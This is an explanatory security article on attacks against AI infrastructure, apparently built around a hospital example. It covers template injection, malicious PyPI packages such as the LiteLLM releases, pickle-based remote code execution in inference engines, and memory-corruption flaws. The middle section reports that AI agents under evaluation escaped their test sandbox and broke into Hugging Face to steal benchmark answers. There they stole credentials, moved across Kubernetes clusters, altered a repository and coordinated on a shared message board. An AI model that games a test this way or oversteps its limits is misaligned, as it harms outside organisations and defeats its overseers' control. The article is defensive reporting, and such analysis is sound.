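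Jinja2 evaluates expressions in a template but not in the values it inserts, so the risk depends on which part the stranger writes. If a patient registers under the name `{{ 7 * 6 }}`, the letter will begin "Dear `{{ 7 * 6 }}`". If the patient can put the same expression in the letter's template, it will begin "Dear 42". The same distinction applied to a flaw in part of LangChain, a framework for applications that use language models. An attacker had to control the template itself, not just the values, according to an advisory in the database of CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre.

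A large dataset may consist of thousands of pieces whose web addresses differ only by a number, so its publisher can use a template instead of writing out every address. One format for listing these addresses comes from fsspec, a Python library that opens files the same way whether they are on a disk, a website or a cloud service. fsspec's *References specification* states that software will render the addresses with Jinja2 or an equivalent. Anyone who publishes a list in this format can therefore include templates, and software that follows the specification will evaluate them.

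Jinja2 has a sandboxed mode that blocks the properties attackers use to reach the rest of Python. The AI testing company Giskard switched its giskard-agents library to this mode in March 2026 to fix a template injection flaw, according to CIRCL. But OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1472* describes a sandbox bug in Jinja2 versions 3.0.0 to 3.1.4 that let attackers run any Python code if they controlled both a template's text and its file name.

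It is safer not to evaluate a stranger's templates at all, and this has been fsspec's default for reference files since version 2026.6.0, released in June 2026 judging by its number. fsspec's *Changelog* lists the change in one line under "Other", so someone skimming for security fixes could easily miss it. Attackers used template evaluation to run code at Hugging Face in July, so the company's workers were presumably running an older version or had template parsing switched on.

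### The intrusion at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a service that opens uploaded datasets and returns their first rows. Nobody at the company decides whether to trust each dataset, so an attacker doesn't need to persuade anyone to load a malicious file. In the July 2026 intrusion, the attackers got in through this service, using both an external file reference and a template.

The attackers were AI models that OpenAI was testing on ExploitGym, which measures how well models find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI ran an unreleased research model and GPT-5.6 Sol as agents, without the safeguards it uses in its products. The agents inferred that Hugging Face might host the test's solutions. To steal them, the agents first left their test environment by exploiting previously unknown flaws in supporting software, then broke into Hugging Face.

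Some of the tasks may have been impossible. According to OpenAI's August 2026 incident report, no model has ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on a message board they had improvised.

On 10 July an agent found 14 working Hugging Face tokens that had ended up in a public dataset. They belonged to ordinary users and gave permission to upload files. The agent posted them on the message board for the other agents.

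Early the next morning, an agent uploaded an HDF5 file that used external storage to point to a file where Linux lists a running program's environment variables, settings that often include passwords and tokens. Three minutes later, the agent had the dataset's first rows, which contained the worker's secrets. They were on the message board within another half an hour. According to Hugging Face's summary of its investigation, quoted at length in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), the same trick also exposed the worker's source code. The agents had not yet run any commands on Hugging Face's machines.

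The loader that opened the HDF5 file also accepted fsspec's reference files, and it evaluated their templates without Jinja2's sandbox. An agent first confirmed, without running a command, that a template could trigger one on the operating system. At 16:07 UTC on 11 July, about eleven and a half hours after the first file read, an agent used the flaw to run a command on a worker. The stolen source code probably made this second flaw easier to find.

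The agents then used the template flaw to install a small control program on the workers. The program checked a public Hugging Face dataset for new commands every five seconds and uploaded the results to the same dataset. According to OpenAI, the agents eventually ran code on 41 workers.

Each worker was a container on a larger machine, called a node. Hugging Face managed its nodes with Kubernetes, which runs containers across groups of machines called clusters. On the evening of 11 July, an agent broke out of a worker's container and took full control of its node. Around midnight, an agent used a credential for the company's Kubernetes access tool to list about 54 destinations, and obtained an administrator's view of one cluster. Early on 12 July, agents started a container in another cluster with access to all the files on its host machine. The agents went from one worker to several clusters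 in under 13 hours.

Along the way they collected credentials for cloud accounts, databases, code repositories, the company's messaging platform and its VPN, the private network that staff use to reach internal systems. On 12 July they connected an outside machine to the VPN, which let them bypass the network protections on the company's source code. Shortly after midnight they downloaded four private repositories.

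Permissions blocked some of what the agents tried. A GPT-5.6 agent took over a worker and obtained temporary credentials for the worker's node, but Kubernetes denied its requests for secrets from elsewhere in the cluster. The agents gained broader access through other credentials, which allowed much more than a program for previewing datasets could need.

### How much the agents did and took

Hugging Face's investigators reconstructed about 17,600 actions that the agents took between 9 and 13 July, in some 6,280 groups of related steps. They worked from logs on an outside machine that the agents had used as a base, and matched these with the company's own records. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives the daily figures.

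| Day in July 2026 | Actions recovered | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 3,779 | Leaving the test environment and setting up remote control |
| 10 | 1,135 | Reconnaissance |
| 11 | 7,677 | Moving through Kubernetes and the network |
| 12 | 3,892 | Internal network and source code |
| 13 | 1,130 | Copying data out, keeping access and cleaning up |

The agents took more than a quarter of these actions before they had read anything from a Hugging Face worker, so the total overstates the activity inside the company. About 12,700 of the actions came in the last three days. They spanned roughly two and a half days, an average of one every 17 seconds. A person could match that pace for an hour or so, but not for a whole weekend without sleep. The true rate may have been higher, since investigators could count only the actions they recovered.

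The agents took much less than their access allowed. The only customer content they opened was five datasets, whose names and files suggest a connection to ExploitGym or to CyberGym, another security benchmark. They downloaded files that included a private 731 MB CyberGym file. The only customer records they read were technical data about search queries. Hugging Face found no changes to other public models, datasets or packages, or to Spaces, the small applications that users host on its site.

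Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, adds that the company found no bulk copying from its databases and no writing to them from the nodes it examined. Dubach warns that a lack of evidence in the logs doesn't prove that nothing left the company, and that the agents may have been able to alter a package even though no malicious one shipped. OpenAI's report supports the second warning, because it shows that the agents had write access to a private source repository. On 13 July they modified the repository, opened a draft change and triggered its automated workflow, which contacted an outside address for them. Nobody merged or released the change.

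### What the later accounts changed

Hugging Face published its first account on 16 July, three days after the last recovered action. It described "two code-execution paths": a dataset loader that ran remote code, and a template injection. The company didn't yet know which model was behind the attack or whether the intruder had reached customer data. It had already revoked the stolen credentials, rebuilt the compromised nodes, and begun replacing other secrets as a precaution.

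The detailed timeline that Hugging Face published on 27 July showed that the first path was the HDF5 file read, which ran no code. Both flaws were in the same configuration-driven loader, but only the template injection executed anything. Several commentators had understandably taken the first path to be the familiar problem of loading scripts. *Hugging Face Hacked* (Chizhik, 2026) described both paths as convenience features. Its advice to protect machines that process outside data in the same way as machines that build and test software is still good.

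This correction affects what other companies should check, because a loader with no support for scripts could have had both flaws. Someone who read only the first account might think that removing loading scripts would have fixed one of them. Forkast, a news site, cites the timeline but still repeats the old description, writing that Hugging Face closed "both code-execution paths".

The timeline also identified the attacker, whose identity OpenAI had made public on 21 July, and said that the only customer content involved was the five datasets. OpenAI's staff had found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents left behind, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them during its own response. That match is good evidence that both companies were investigating the same intrusion.

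In late August, OpenAI's report added the count of 41 workers, the four code repositories and the draft change. It also described another HDF5 technique, in which a crafted dataset made a worker return a small piece of its memory that should have stayed private. The HDF Group had said the incident involved no memory-safety error in HDF5. That statement now looks too broad, unless the error was in Hugging Face's code around the library.

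The AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research independently examined the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) says that three of its staff worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. Hugging Face's summary had mostly described a single agent, but Greenblatt (2026), one of the three, puts the number at about 1,200 agents in separate test environments, sharing the message board between 7 and 13 July. The investigation focused on how the models behaved and cooperated, so it is a weaker check on the damage inside Hugging Face. The public depends mainly on OpenAI and Hugging Face for information about that damage, although OpenAI had the security company CrowdStrike validate its key findings, and Hugging Face also brought in outside specialists.

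### An ordinary flaw or a new kind of attacker?

Some security specialists consider the intrusion fairly ordinary. Elastic, which sells detection software, calls the route "familiar" and matches each stage to rules its customers could already switch on. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* argues that only the attacker's speed and autonomy were new, and that the remedies are old ones, such as isolating whatever runs code and giving each program only the access it needs.

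The details of the break-in support this view. The agents got in through a documented feature from 1998 and a template engine running without its sandbox. The worker that opened strangers' files had valuable secrets in its environment, and one credential revealed dozens of other places the agents could go. A skilled person could have exploited all of these weaknesses, and fixing them would have stopped a human attacker just as well.

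Other sources focus more on who carried out the attack. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) describes a shift from AI-assisted hacking to AI-led operations. OpenAI calls the attack the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking without authorisation. Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, considers it "very sophisticated".

Schneier compares the incident to the Morris worm, a self-copying program from 1988 that was also an experiment that got out of control. A worm repeats the methods its author gave it, but these agents discovered new flaws and chose their next steps based on what they found. They also shared their results. After one agent read a worker's files, agents in separate evaluations reproduced the technique, and all of them had access to a stolen credential on the message board.

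It is harder to tell how much faster this made the attack, because nobody has timed a human team against the same flaws. A good team might also have reached several clusters within a day, but keeping up so much parallel work through two nights would have taken a lot of people. The agents also had unusually few safeguards. OpenAI later found that its ordinary product setup could make attacks on outside infrastructure more than 100 times rarer in the same test. Such safeguards may make accidents less likely, but a criminal with a capable model would have no reason to keep them on.

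Hugging Face also used AI in its defence. A language model that sorts security alerts helped it notice the intrusion, and others analysed the attack logs in hours, which the company says would usually take days. Commercial models would not process the logs because the logs contained real attack commands, so the company ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines.

Both views seem right about different things. The ordinary flaws let a dataset run code on a worker, and an organisation like the hospital can fix them. The automated attacker affects how much time the hospital would have to respond if it missed one. The agents ran their first command at Hugging Face on a Saturday afternoon, UTC, and had reached several clusters by Sunday morning, so staff who first looked at the alerts on Monday would have been too late. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one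 reaches someone within minutes on any day of the week.

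## How do software packages carry malicious code into training and deployment?

The hospital's data scientists use pip, Python's standard installer, to install free packages from the Python Package Index (PyPI), a public site where anyone can publish. An attacker who hides code in a model or a dataset must find a way to get it executed. Packages make this easy because people install them in order to run them, so the attacker's main difficulty is getting the malicious version onto the victim's machine.

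An attacker can publish a package under a name that resembles a popular one and hope that someone mistypes the popular name. A more effective method is a supply chain attack, in which the attacker compromises something that victims already install or download, so that they bring in the malicious code themselves.

### Three moments when a package can run code

A package can run code during installation. Some packages come as source code with a build script, often named `setup.py`, which pip runs to build them. Most popular packages also come ready-built, and pip unpacks those without running any of their code.

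The second opportunity comes when a program imports the package. Python then runs the package's opening file, `__init__.py`, from top to bottom. If that file contains the line `print("hello")`, every program that imports the package prints "hello" before using any of the package's functions.

The third is less well known. Each time Python starts, it looks through the folder of installed packages for files whose names end in `.pth`. These files normally list more folders to search, but Python executes any line in them that begins with `import`:

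```python
import sys; print("hello")
```

If a package leaves a file with this line in the folder, every Python program in that environment prints hello as it starts, even programs that don't use the package. Pip is also a Python program, so trying to uninstall the package with pip would run the code again.

| Moment | What sets the code off | Who escapes it |
|---|---|---|
| Installation | Pip builds the package from source | Anyone who installs a ready-built copy |
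| Import | A program imports the package | Anyone who installs the package but never uses it |
| Interpreter start | Any Python program starts in that environment | Anyone who deletes the file before running Python again |

### Packages that nobody chose

Most packages need other packages, called dependencies, and those have dependencies of their own. The hospital might choose one framework for building agents and get several dozen packages with it. One of them could well be LiteLLM, a library and gateway that gives programs a single interface to more than 100 language models. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) lists agent frameworks among the tools that can install the package as a dependency, so a team can run LiteLLM without having heard of it.

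The list of required packages may also leave the version open. The line `litellm==1.82.6` pins the package to that release, while `litellm` and `litellm>=1.80` both let pip fetch the newest one. If the version is open, the program that the hospital builds on Tuesday may contain different code from the one it built on Monday, even though nobody at the hospital changed anything. This is usually convenient because the hospital gets bug fixes without any work, but it can get a malicious release in the same way.

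### From a security scanner to LiteLLM

The attack on LiteLLM in March 2026 began with Trivy, a free scanner that checks software for known flaws. *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim* (Korolevski and Polkovnychenko, 2026) traces the attack to an automated job in Trivy's repository on GitHub, a site where developers keep source code and run such jobs. This type of job runs code that outsiders propose and gives it access to the project's secrets.

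On 19 March the attackers published a malicious version of Trivy. They also rewrote 76 of the 77 tags on one Trivy component, according to The CyberSec Guru's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026). Tags are labels that other projects use to select a version of a tool, so a project that named an old, trusted version in its settings could still have received the malicious one. Four days later, Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* reports, the attackers used the same infrastructure against KICS, a security tool from Checkmarx.

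LiteLLM's developers ran Trivy as a precaution in their build system, the service that automatically tests, packages and publishes their software. In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), who run the company behind LiteLLM, describe three mistakes that let attackers in through Trivy.

- The build system fetched Trivy without a pinned version.
- Every step of the build shared one environment, so the scanner ran alongside the steps that published releases.
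- That environment held permanent credentials for PyPI and for the registries where LiteLLM publishes its container images.

The malicious version of the Trivy scanner could read publishing credentials, which a scanner does not need, and the attackers used it to steal a token for uploading LiteLLM releases to PyPI.

The token let the attackers upload packages to PyPI without using the build system. They uploaded version 1.82.7 at 10:39 UTC on 24 March and version 1.82.8 soon after. The source code on GitHub stayed clean, so a user who read it before upgrading would have found nothing wrong.

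LiteLLM version 1.82.7 had malicious code in its gateway server file, and the code ran when a program imported that file. Version 1.82.8 had the same code plus a `.pth` file, so the code ran whenever Python started.

This difference probably explains why official descriptions of the trigger disagree. The advisory reproduced by Openwall (2026) describes code that runs when a program imports any module from the package. NHS Digital (2026) warned British health organisations that the code ran whenever Python started, which is correct for 1.82.8. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes malware that "ran on install", which is slightly imprecise, though a build machine will usually start Python again within seconds of installing its packages.

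The malware searched environment variables and files for cloud credentials, database passwords, Kubernetes tokens and the SSH keys used to log in to other machines. It encrypted what it found and sent it to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own. Separately from the tampered package, attackers have also targeted live LiteLLM gateways.

The company FutureSearch was the first to report the malware to PyPI. According to its report, *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026), by 13:03 UTC the project owner's account had closed the public GitHub discussion of the problem as "not planned" and hundreds of bots had flooded it with spam, which made it harder to warn others. FutureSearch concluded that the attackers very likely controlled the owner's account as well.

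### How long, and how many victims?

LiteLLM's maintainers say the malicious package was available for about 40 minutes, and many later reports repeat this figure. PyPI measured 2 hours and 32 minutes from the upload until it quarantined the package. PyPI's figure is much more convincing because PyPI carried out the quarantine and has the records. It also received its first report of the malware 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload, when a 40-minute exposure would already have ended.

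Other estimates are longer. NHS Digital puts the quarantine at 13:38 UTC, which gives about three hours. Legit Security's *When Your Scanner Becomes the Weapon* (2026) gives about five and a half hours, probably because it counts until 16:00, by which time LiteLLM and PyPI had deleted the two versions. LiteLLM told users to check everything they had installed up to 16:00, which is sensible for anyone going through old logs.

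The download counts differ too. PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the two versions, while InfoQ's *PyPI Supply Chain Attack Compromises LiteLLM, Enabling the Exfiltration of Sensitive Information* (2026) reports more than 40,000. The smaller number may cover a shorter period, since PyPI's total averages about 780 downloads a minute, which would reach 40,000 in 51 minutes.

People normally install LiteLLM about 1,700 times a minute. PyPI concluded that 40% to 50% of all installations had no pinned version and used the newest one.

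Neither PyPI nor the maintainers have published the number of victims, and the download count is a poor substitute. One company's build system may download the same package hundreds of times a day, and some downloads go to mirrors that never run the code.

The stolen data is the best evidence of who was hit. In August the security company Hudson Rock analysed a 153 GB archive of this data, with 433,909 files. InfoStealers' *Largest AI Supply Chain Breach of 2026* (2026) reports that the company traced 118,829 dumps from build machines to 2,488 corporate domains. Each dump is a copy of the settings and secrets the malware found during a build.

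CloudSEK, another security company, linked a similar collection to more than 2,500 organisations. The Hacker News' *Malicious LiteLLM Releases Tied to Trivy Hack May Have Exposed 2,100+ Organizations* (2026) rightly warns that such totals are not a count of victims. A dump is good evidence that the malware ran and sent data out, but not that anyone later used the credentials, or even that they still worked.

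Hudson Rock reported 118,829 dumps, almost one for every download that PyPI counted. That ratio is hard to believe if many downloads never ran. A single run may have produced several dumps, or the archive may include data from other attacks in the same campaign.

However, GitGuardian's *Inside the LiteLLM Hack* (2026) points out that many dumps contain working passwords but no company name, email address or internal host name, so nobody can warn the owners. Even a name can mislead. The email address in one dump belonged to the broadcaster SiriusXM, but the machine belonged to a subsidiary, AdsWizz. The true number of organisations could therefore be lower or higher than 2,500.

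### The breach at Mercor

Mercor supplies leading AI companies with human experts to help train AI models. At the end of March it became the first organisation to confirm publicly that the LiteLLM attack had affected it, according to SANS Internet Storm Center (2026).

Mercor confirmed few details. The Record's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM* quotes a company statement that its security team had "moved promptly to contain and remediate the incident". Outside forensic specialists were helping the company investigate.

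The larger numbers come from Lapsus$, a gang that steals data and publicises its thefts. Lapsus$ claimed to have about 4 terabytes of Mercor's data, including 939 GB of source code. The Record describes a claim of hundreds of gigabytes, and Mercor's spokesperson did not immediately respond to its questions. TechInformed's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to compromised LiteLLM packages* notes that the company had not yet confirmed whether any data was stolen, or what it was. Lapsus$ has an obvious interest in claiming a large theft, because that puts more pressure on the victim.

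The claim could still be true, but then the LiteLLM malware probably didn't collect most of the data. Hudson Rock's archive covers thousands of organisations and is only 153 GB, about a twenty-sixth of what Lapsus$ claimed from Mercor alone. Compression could account for part of that gap, though hardly all of it. More likely, someone used stolen credentials to log in to Mercor's systems and copied the data from there. Researchers attribute the malicious LiteLLM releases to a different group, TeamPCP, so the credentials may have changed hands.

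Dina (2026), in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*, reported in July that Mercor had lost its work for Meta because of the breach. By then, Mercor was nevertheless in talks that would double its valuation to $20 billion. The lost work suggests that Meta took the incident seriously, but it is not evidence for the 4-terabyte figure.

### Why a few hours are enough

On 30 April 2026, attackers compromised PyTorch Lightning, a framework that organises the code for training models in PyTorch, in a similar way. Versions 2.6.2 and 2.6.3 contained malware that began stealing data when a program imported the package.

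This trigger is weaker than the start-up file in LiteLLM 1.82.8, because a copy that nobody imported would have done nothing. The difference is small in practice, since people install a training framework in order to import it, and a training script usually does so in its first few lines. At the hospital, that script would run on the machine with the patient notes and the cloud token. LiteLLM's start-up file could still affect more machines, including those where the package was installed only as another package's dependency and never used.

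PyPI can remove a malicious release quickly only if someone notices it. For LiteLLM, about half of the exposure time passed before the first report, and PyPI took another 1 hour and 12 minutes to act on it. Three days later the same campaign hit telnyx, a package for telephone services. By then PyPI could use an automatic system that quarantines a package once enough trusted people have reported it. The malicious telnyx releases still stayed up for 3 hours and 42 minutes, because the first report came after 1 hour and 45 minutes and the quarantine nearly two hours after that.

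A couple of hours can be enough for an attack because much of the downloading is automatic. Build systems fetch new releases even at night and at weekends, and the malware needs to run only once on each machine. This is why PyPI advises developers to set their installers to ignore any release less than a few days old.

Stolen credentials also keep working after LiteLLM is deleted. A permanent cloud key copied in March still works in August unless its owner has revoked it. Attackers may use stolen credentials much sooner. They compromised LiteLLM a second time in October, and Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, reports that within about four and a half hours of uploading the malicious version, they were trying stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which AI models the accounts could use. Criminals do this to run models at the victim's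 expense.

### Why attackers want build systems

A build system often installs dozens of packages and tools written by other people, and also holds the credentials for publishing its owner's software. Malware in one of those packages can steal the credentials, and the attackers can then use them to put malware into the owner's software. Other build systems install that software, and the malware can spread from them in the same way. Most machines that install packages never publish any. If malware stole the credentials from a data scientist's laptop at the hospital, the hospital would suffer, but the thieves could not use them to reach other users of PyPI.

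PyPI describes this as a cycle that continues as long as it produces new credentials. The campaign went from Trivy to LiteLLM in five days. Datadog Security Labs traces it through Trivy, JavaScript packages, Checkmarx and PyPI. It emphasises that the attackers compromised the real projects rather than publishing imitations.

Earlier attacks on machine learning packages were simpler. Test versions of PyTorch depended on a package called torchtriton, which PyTorch's developers hosted on their own site. In December 2022, an attacker published a malicious package with the same name on PyPI. Pip preferred the copy on PyPI, so for about five days people who installed the test versions on Linux received the attacker's package instead.

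The December 2024 attack on Ultralytics, a popular computer vision library, was closer to those of 2026. Attackers put a command in the name of a branch, a separate line of changes to a project's code. An automated job inserted the name into a script, and the command ran as part of that script, much as a template engine evaluates an expression in its text. This gave the attackers control of the build system, which they used to publish releases containing a cryptocurrency miner. PyPI published an analysis the following week.

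LiteLLM's second compromise shows that an attacker inside a build system can use it to publish malicious code. After the March attack, the developers separated the steps of their build and replaced permanent publishing credentials with short-lived ones. Those changes addressed the route used in that attack, but in October the attackers got in another way and made LiteLLM's own pipeline publish the malicious release.

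Wang (2026) gives the developers' account in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*. On 27 May someone at LiteLLM accidentally published a settings file containing the master key to an internal tool for running agents. The team deleted the file within about three hours, according to GitGuardian, and noted that the key needed revoking, but nobody revoked it.

On 10 October an attacker used the key to enter the tool and found a GitHub token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation. The tool's agents needed a token to propose code changes, but this one gave full control of every repository. The attacker used it to run automated jobs that collected more secrets, including two engineers' tokens.

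The attacker then tried to make LiteLLM's release system take its package from a malicious repository. They first proposed this as an ordinary change, but could not get the required approval, so they used the owner's token to turn off the approval requirement.

The one remaining safeguard was the release process, which normally required an engineer to start a release and a special account, locked to a physical device in the office, to approve it. That same week, the developers had relaxed this rule to publish fixes more often, so any two engineers could now release a version together. The attacker had stolen two engineers' tokens and used one to start the release and the other to approve it.

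Version 1.107.0 appeared at about 11:40 UTC on 21 October, which was 4:40 a.m. at LiteLLM's offices. PyPI had frozen it by 13:23. The pipeline had also built the malware into the container images, which stayed up for nearly another hour while colleagues woke the people who could remove them. In March, by contrast, the official container image had been safe because it used a pinned version of the package.

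*Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor* (Singh, 2026) describes two files in the release that Python runs whenever it starts. One was a `.pth` file that stole credentials, and the other was a backdoor named `sitecustomize.py`. The security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads, but no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach by 26 October.

Australian police have charged two men they allege are members of TeamPCP, the group researchers blame for the March attack. According to GitGuardian's 3 November update, no source had linked the two attacks.

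Relaxing the approval rule made the October release easier, but the release may have been possible anyway. Wang acknowledges that the owner's token would also have let the attacker remove the rule altogether, and thinks the attacker used the engineers' tokens mainly because this would leave fewer suspicious entries in the logs.

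## How can an attacker run code on a live model server or application?

Once the hospital's summariser is running, staff in several departments send it notes over the network, and the server has to process whatever arrives. An attacker who can send it a request needs a message that the server, or a program connected to it, will treat as instructions. The attack doesn't require anyone at the hospital to download a model or install a package.

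### Why one model needs many processes

A model with 70 billion weights, each stored in two bytes, takes up 140 GB. A widely used graphics processor has 80 GB of memory, so the model won't fit on one. The inference engine, the program that runs a trained model and returns its answers, splits the weights across several processors and usually starts a separate worker process for each.

Suppose a nurse pastes in a note for a summary. One process receives the note and splits it into tokens, the short pieces of text that the model works with. Another process decides which requests to handle together and sends instructions to the workers, which each do part of the calculation and pass on their results. The engine repeats much of this for every token of the summary, so the processes exchange many messages.

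Some of these messages travel between machines. A large service may use one group of machines to process prompts and another to generate the answers. vLLM, a popular inference engine, can split the work this way using a system called Mooncake. Corgea's *vLLM Allows Remote Code Execution via Mooncake Integration* explains that this setup must open network connections so the machines can pass work to each other.

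The processes are Python programs that exchange Python objects, so developers need a way to serialize those objects. Many engines send the messages with ZeroMQ, a messaging library. Its Python version has a function, `recv_pyobj`, that receives a message and unpickles it in one step. A pickle is a program that runs when loaded. If someone sent the greeting pickle from the section on loading models to a server that calls `recv_pyobj`, the server would print hello.

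ZeroMQ accepts connections without a password unless the developer sets one up. If there is no password and the server loads pickles it receives, anyone who can connect to the port can send a pickle that names a Python function, and the server will call that function as it loads the pickle.

The address a program listens on determines which machines can connect to it. A program that listens on localhost accepts connections only from its own machine, while one that listens on every network interface accepts them from any machine that can reach it. Operators can't always choose the address. According to Corgea, vLLM's Mooncake integration listened on every interface, and operators could not restrict it to a private network.

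Another part of vLLM did let operators enter an address, but OSV's *PYSEC-2026-567* explains that the underlying PyTorch component listened on every interface whatever address it received. An administrator who entered a private address could reasonably have thought the port was private. PyTorch's developers said the behaviour was intentional, so vLLM's developers wrote a workaround.

### How copied code spread the flaw

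In 2024, researchers at Oligo Security found that Meta's Llama Stack, a framework for applications built on Meta's models, unpickled messages from a ZeroMQ port that required no login. They then found the same pattern in most of the other major engines. The company published the results in *ShadowMQ* in November 2025.

| Software | Response | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Meta Llama Stack (CVE-2024-50050) | Replaced pickle with JSON, a plain text format | October 2024 |
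| vLLM (CVE-2025-30165) | Made a newer engine without the flaw the default | May 2025 |
| NVIDIA TensorRT-LLM (CVE-2025-23254) | Kept out messages from senders without a shared key | May 2025 |
| Modular Max Server (CVE-2025-60455) | Replaced pickle with MessagePack, a compact data format | June 2025 |
| SGLang | Fixed it incompletely | As of November 2025 |
| Microsoft Sarathi-Serve, a research framework | No fix | As of November 2025 |

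The flaw spread partly because developers copied code. The vulnerable file in SGLang begins with the words "Adapted from vLLM", and Modular's server borrowed from both vLLM and SGLang. Copied code doesn't receive the original's patches, so the fix in vLLM didn't fix SGLang. A search for known SGLang flaws would have missed this one because it had no separate CVE for SGLang.

Oligo Security argues that developers of inference engines compete on speed and naturally borrow fast code from each other, and that documentation rarely warns about functions like `recv_pyobj`, so it doesn't blame carelessness. That seems fair, though copying may not explain every case. The examples of copied files come from SGLang and Modular, and developers at Meta or NVIDIA could have picked the same convenient function independently.

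The fixes also differ in strength. JSON and MessagePack can describe numbers, text and lists, but reading them doesn't call functions, so replacing pickle with either one removes the danger. NVIDIA kept pickle and added a check called an HMAC, a short code that the sender calculates from the message and a secret key. The receiver recalculates the code and rejects the message if the two don't match. This blocks attackers who don't have the key, but an attacker who takes over one worker gets its key and can probably run code on the others.

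It is hard to estimate how many servers were at risk. The researchers searched the internet for the greeting that every ZeroMQ port sends and found thousands, including some that clearly belonged to working inference servers. But the same search would also have found programs that use ZeroMQ and never unpickle their messages. The severity of the original Meta flaw is also uncertain. The Hacker News (2025) lists two scores for it, 6.3 (medium) and 9.3 (critical).

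The same mistake kept appearing after the report. VulnCheck's *LMDeploy Remote Code Execution via Unsafe Pickle Deserialization* describes it in LMDeploy, another engine that can spread its work across machines. LMDeploy checked each message's type only after unpickling it, when any code inside had already run. The flaw affects versions from 0.9.2 until 0.16.0, which fixes it.

### A robot and a shared cache

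LeRobot is Hugging Face's free software for controlling robots. A robot's computer is often too weak to run a large model, so LeRobot can send camera images and other readings to a more powerful machine, the policy server, which computes the robot's next movements and sends them back. The robot's computer and the server exchanged pickles over gRPC, a system for calling functions on another machine, without a login or encryption.

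This flaw let an attacker run code on either the server or the robot's computer, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-25874*, an entry in the US government's database of flaws. The attacker could pose as a robot to attack the server, or as the server to attack a robot. Because the connection wasn't encrypted, someone on the network between the two could probably also have altered messages in transit.

The Hacker News (2026) reported the flaw in April with a severity score of 9.3, when LeRobot had nearly 24,000 stars on GitHub. Stars count the people who have bookmarked a project, many of whom will never have connected a robot to a server. NVD lists versions up to 0.5.1 as affected, while Positive Technologies' *Lerobot · Lerobot · CVE-2026-25874* lists every version before 0.6.0, so 0.6.0 is most likely the first safe one. The flaw is slightly embarrassing for Hugging Face, which created the safetensors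 format so that people could stop sharing models as pickles.

LMCache makes inference engines faster by storing intermediate results. If ten doctors ask about the same long patient history, the engine can reuse what it calculated for the first doctor. In one mode, the cache runs as a separate server that the workers reach over ZeroMQ. The Hacker News' *Unpatched Critical LMCache Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code Remotely* (2026) reports that the server unpickled part of one type of message while still reading the message, before checking its type. JFrog disclosed the flaw, CVE-2026-105192, on 7 October 2026.

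By default this server listens only on localhost, so other machines can't reach it. But people run a separate cache server largely so that several machines can share it, which requires opening the port. LMCache's own Kubernetes example listened on every network interface, so someone who followed it would have had an exposed server. JFrog's score of 9.8 is for a server set up this way. The official container images also ran LMCache as root, the account with full control of a Linux system, although the container still limits what that account can reach.

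There was no fix on the day of disclosure. Version 0.5.6 was available by 16 October, according to OffSeq's *LMCache* (2026). It replaces pickle with MessagePack and a list of permitted types. The developers also changed the example to listen on localhost and the containers to run without root. Operators running versions 0.3.9 to 0.5.5 need to upgrade, and they probably have to upgrade the cache server and its workers together because the new version uses a different message format.

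JFrog pointed out that a firewall would only partly protect those who couldn't upgrade yet, because any machine still allowed to connect could run code. At the hospital, that could include a worker that had already loaded a stranger's dataset. One GitHub user has also alleged that LMCache let people read other customers' cached data. The maintainers had not confirmed this as of 7 October.

### Writing outside the buffer

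Pickle runs code because its designers let it call functions. Memory corruption can let an attacker run code even in a program with no such feature, because of a mistake in how the program handles memory.

Memory is a row of numbered cells. A buffer is a stretch of cells that a program sets aside for one piece of data. For example, a buffer might occupy cells 100 to 103, while cell 104 holds the location of the function that the program will call next. If the program copies five values into the buffer without checking whether they fit, the fifth value overwrites that location.

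Python prevents this by checking every access to a list and stopping with an error if the position doesn't exist. C and C++ mostly leave such checks to the programmer. This is partly why they are faster, and developers use them for the parts of an inference engine that do the heavy calculation.

The program usually then crashes, because the fifth value isn't a meaningful location and the processor finds no instructions there. But if an attacker chose that value carefully, it may be the location of real instructions, and the processor will carry them out. Modern systems generally don't execute bytes that arrived as data, so attackers tend to reuse pieces of the program's own code in an order they choose.

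To do this, attackers have to know where those pieces are. Operating systems make that difficult with address space layout randomisation (ASLR), which puts the parts of a program at different addresses each time it starts. An attacker who guesses wrong usually crashes the program and has to start again. Attackers therefore often combine two flaws, one that lets them write outside the intended area of memory and one that reveals an address.

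OSV's *CVE-2026-21869* (2026) describes an example of the first kind in llama.cpp, a C++ engine that many people use to run models on their own computers. A request to its server could include a setting for how much old text to discard when a conversation became too long. The server did not check that this number was positive, so a negative number made it write outside its buffer when the conversation reached the limit.

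### The llama.cpp flaw of November 2026

llama.cpp also has an optional program, the RPC server, that lets several machines share the work of running one model. Other machines send it tensors, which are arrays of numbers, and tell it what to do with them, such as copying one onto another.

Before copying data, the llama.cpp server is supposed to check that the destination is inside a buffer. Faisal (2026), in *Critical llama.cpp Flaw Lets Attackers Run Code on AI Servers*, explains that the server skipped this check if the destination tensor had zero elements. It still copied the data, which could overwrite memory elsewhere in the program. The attacker didn't have to guess where to write, because the server had no login and sent the addresses of its buffers to anyone who connected.

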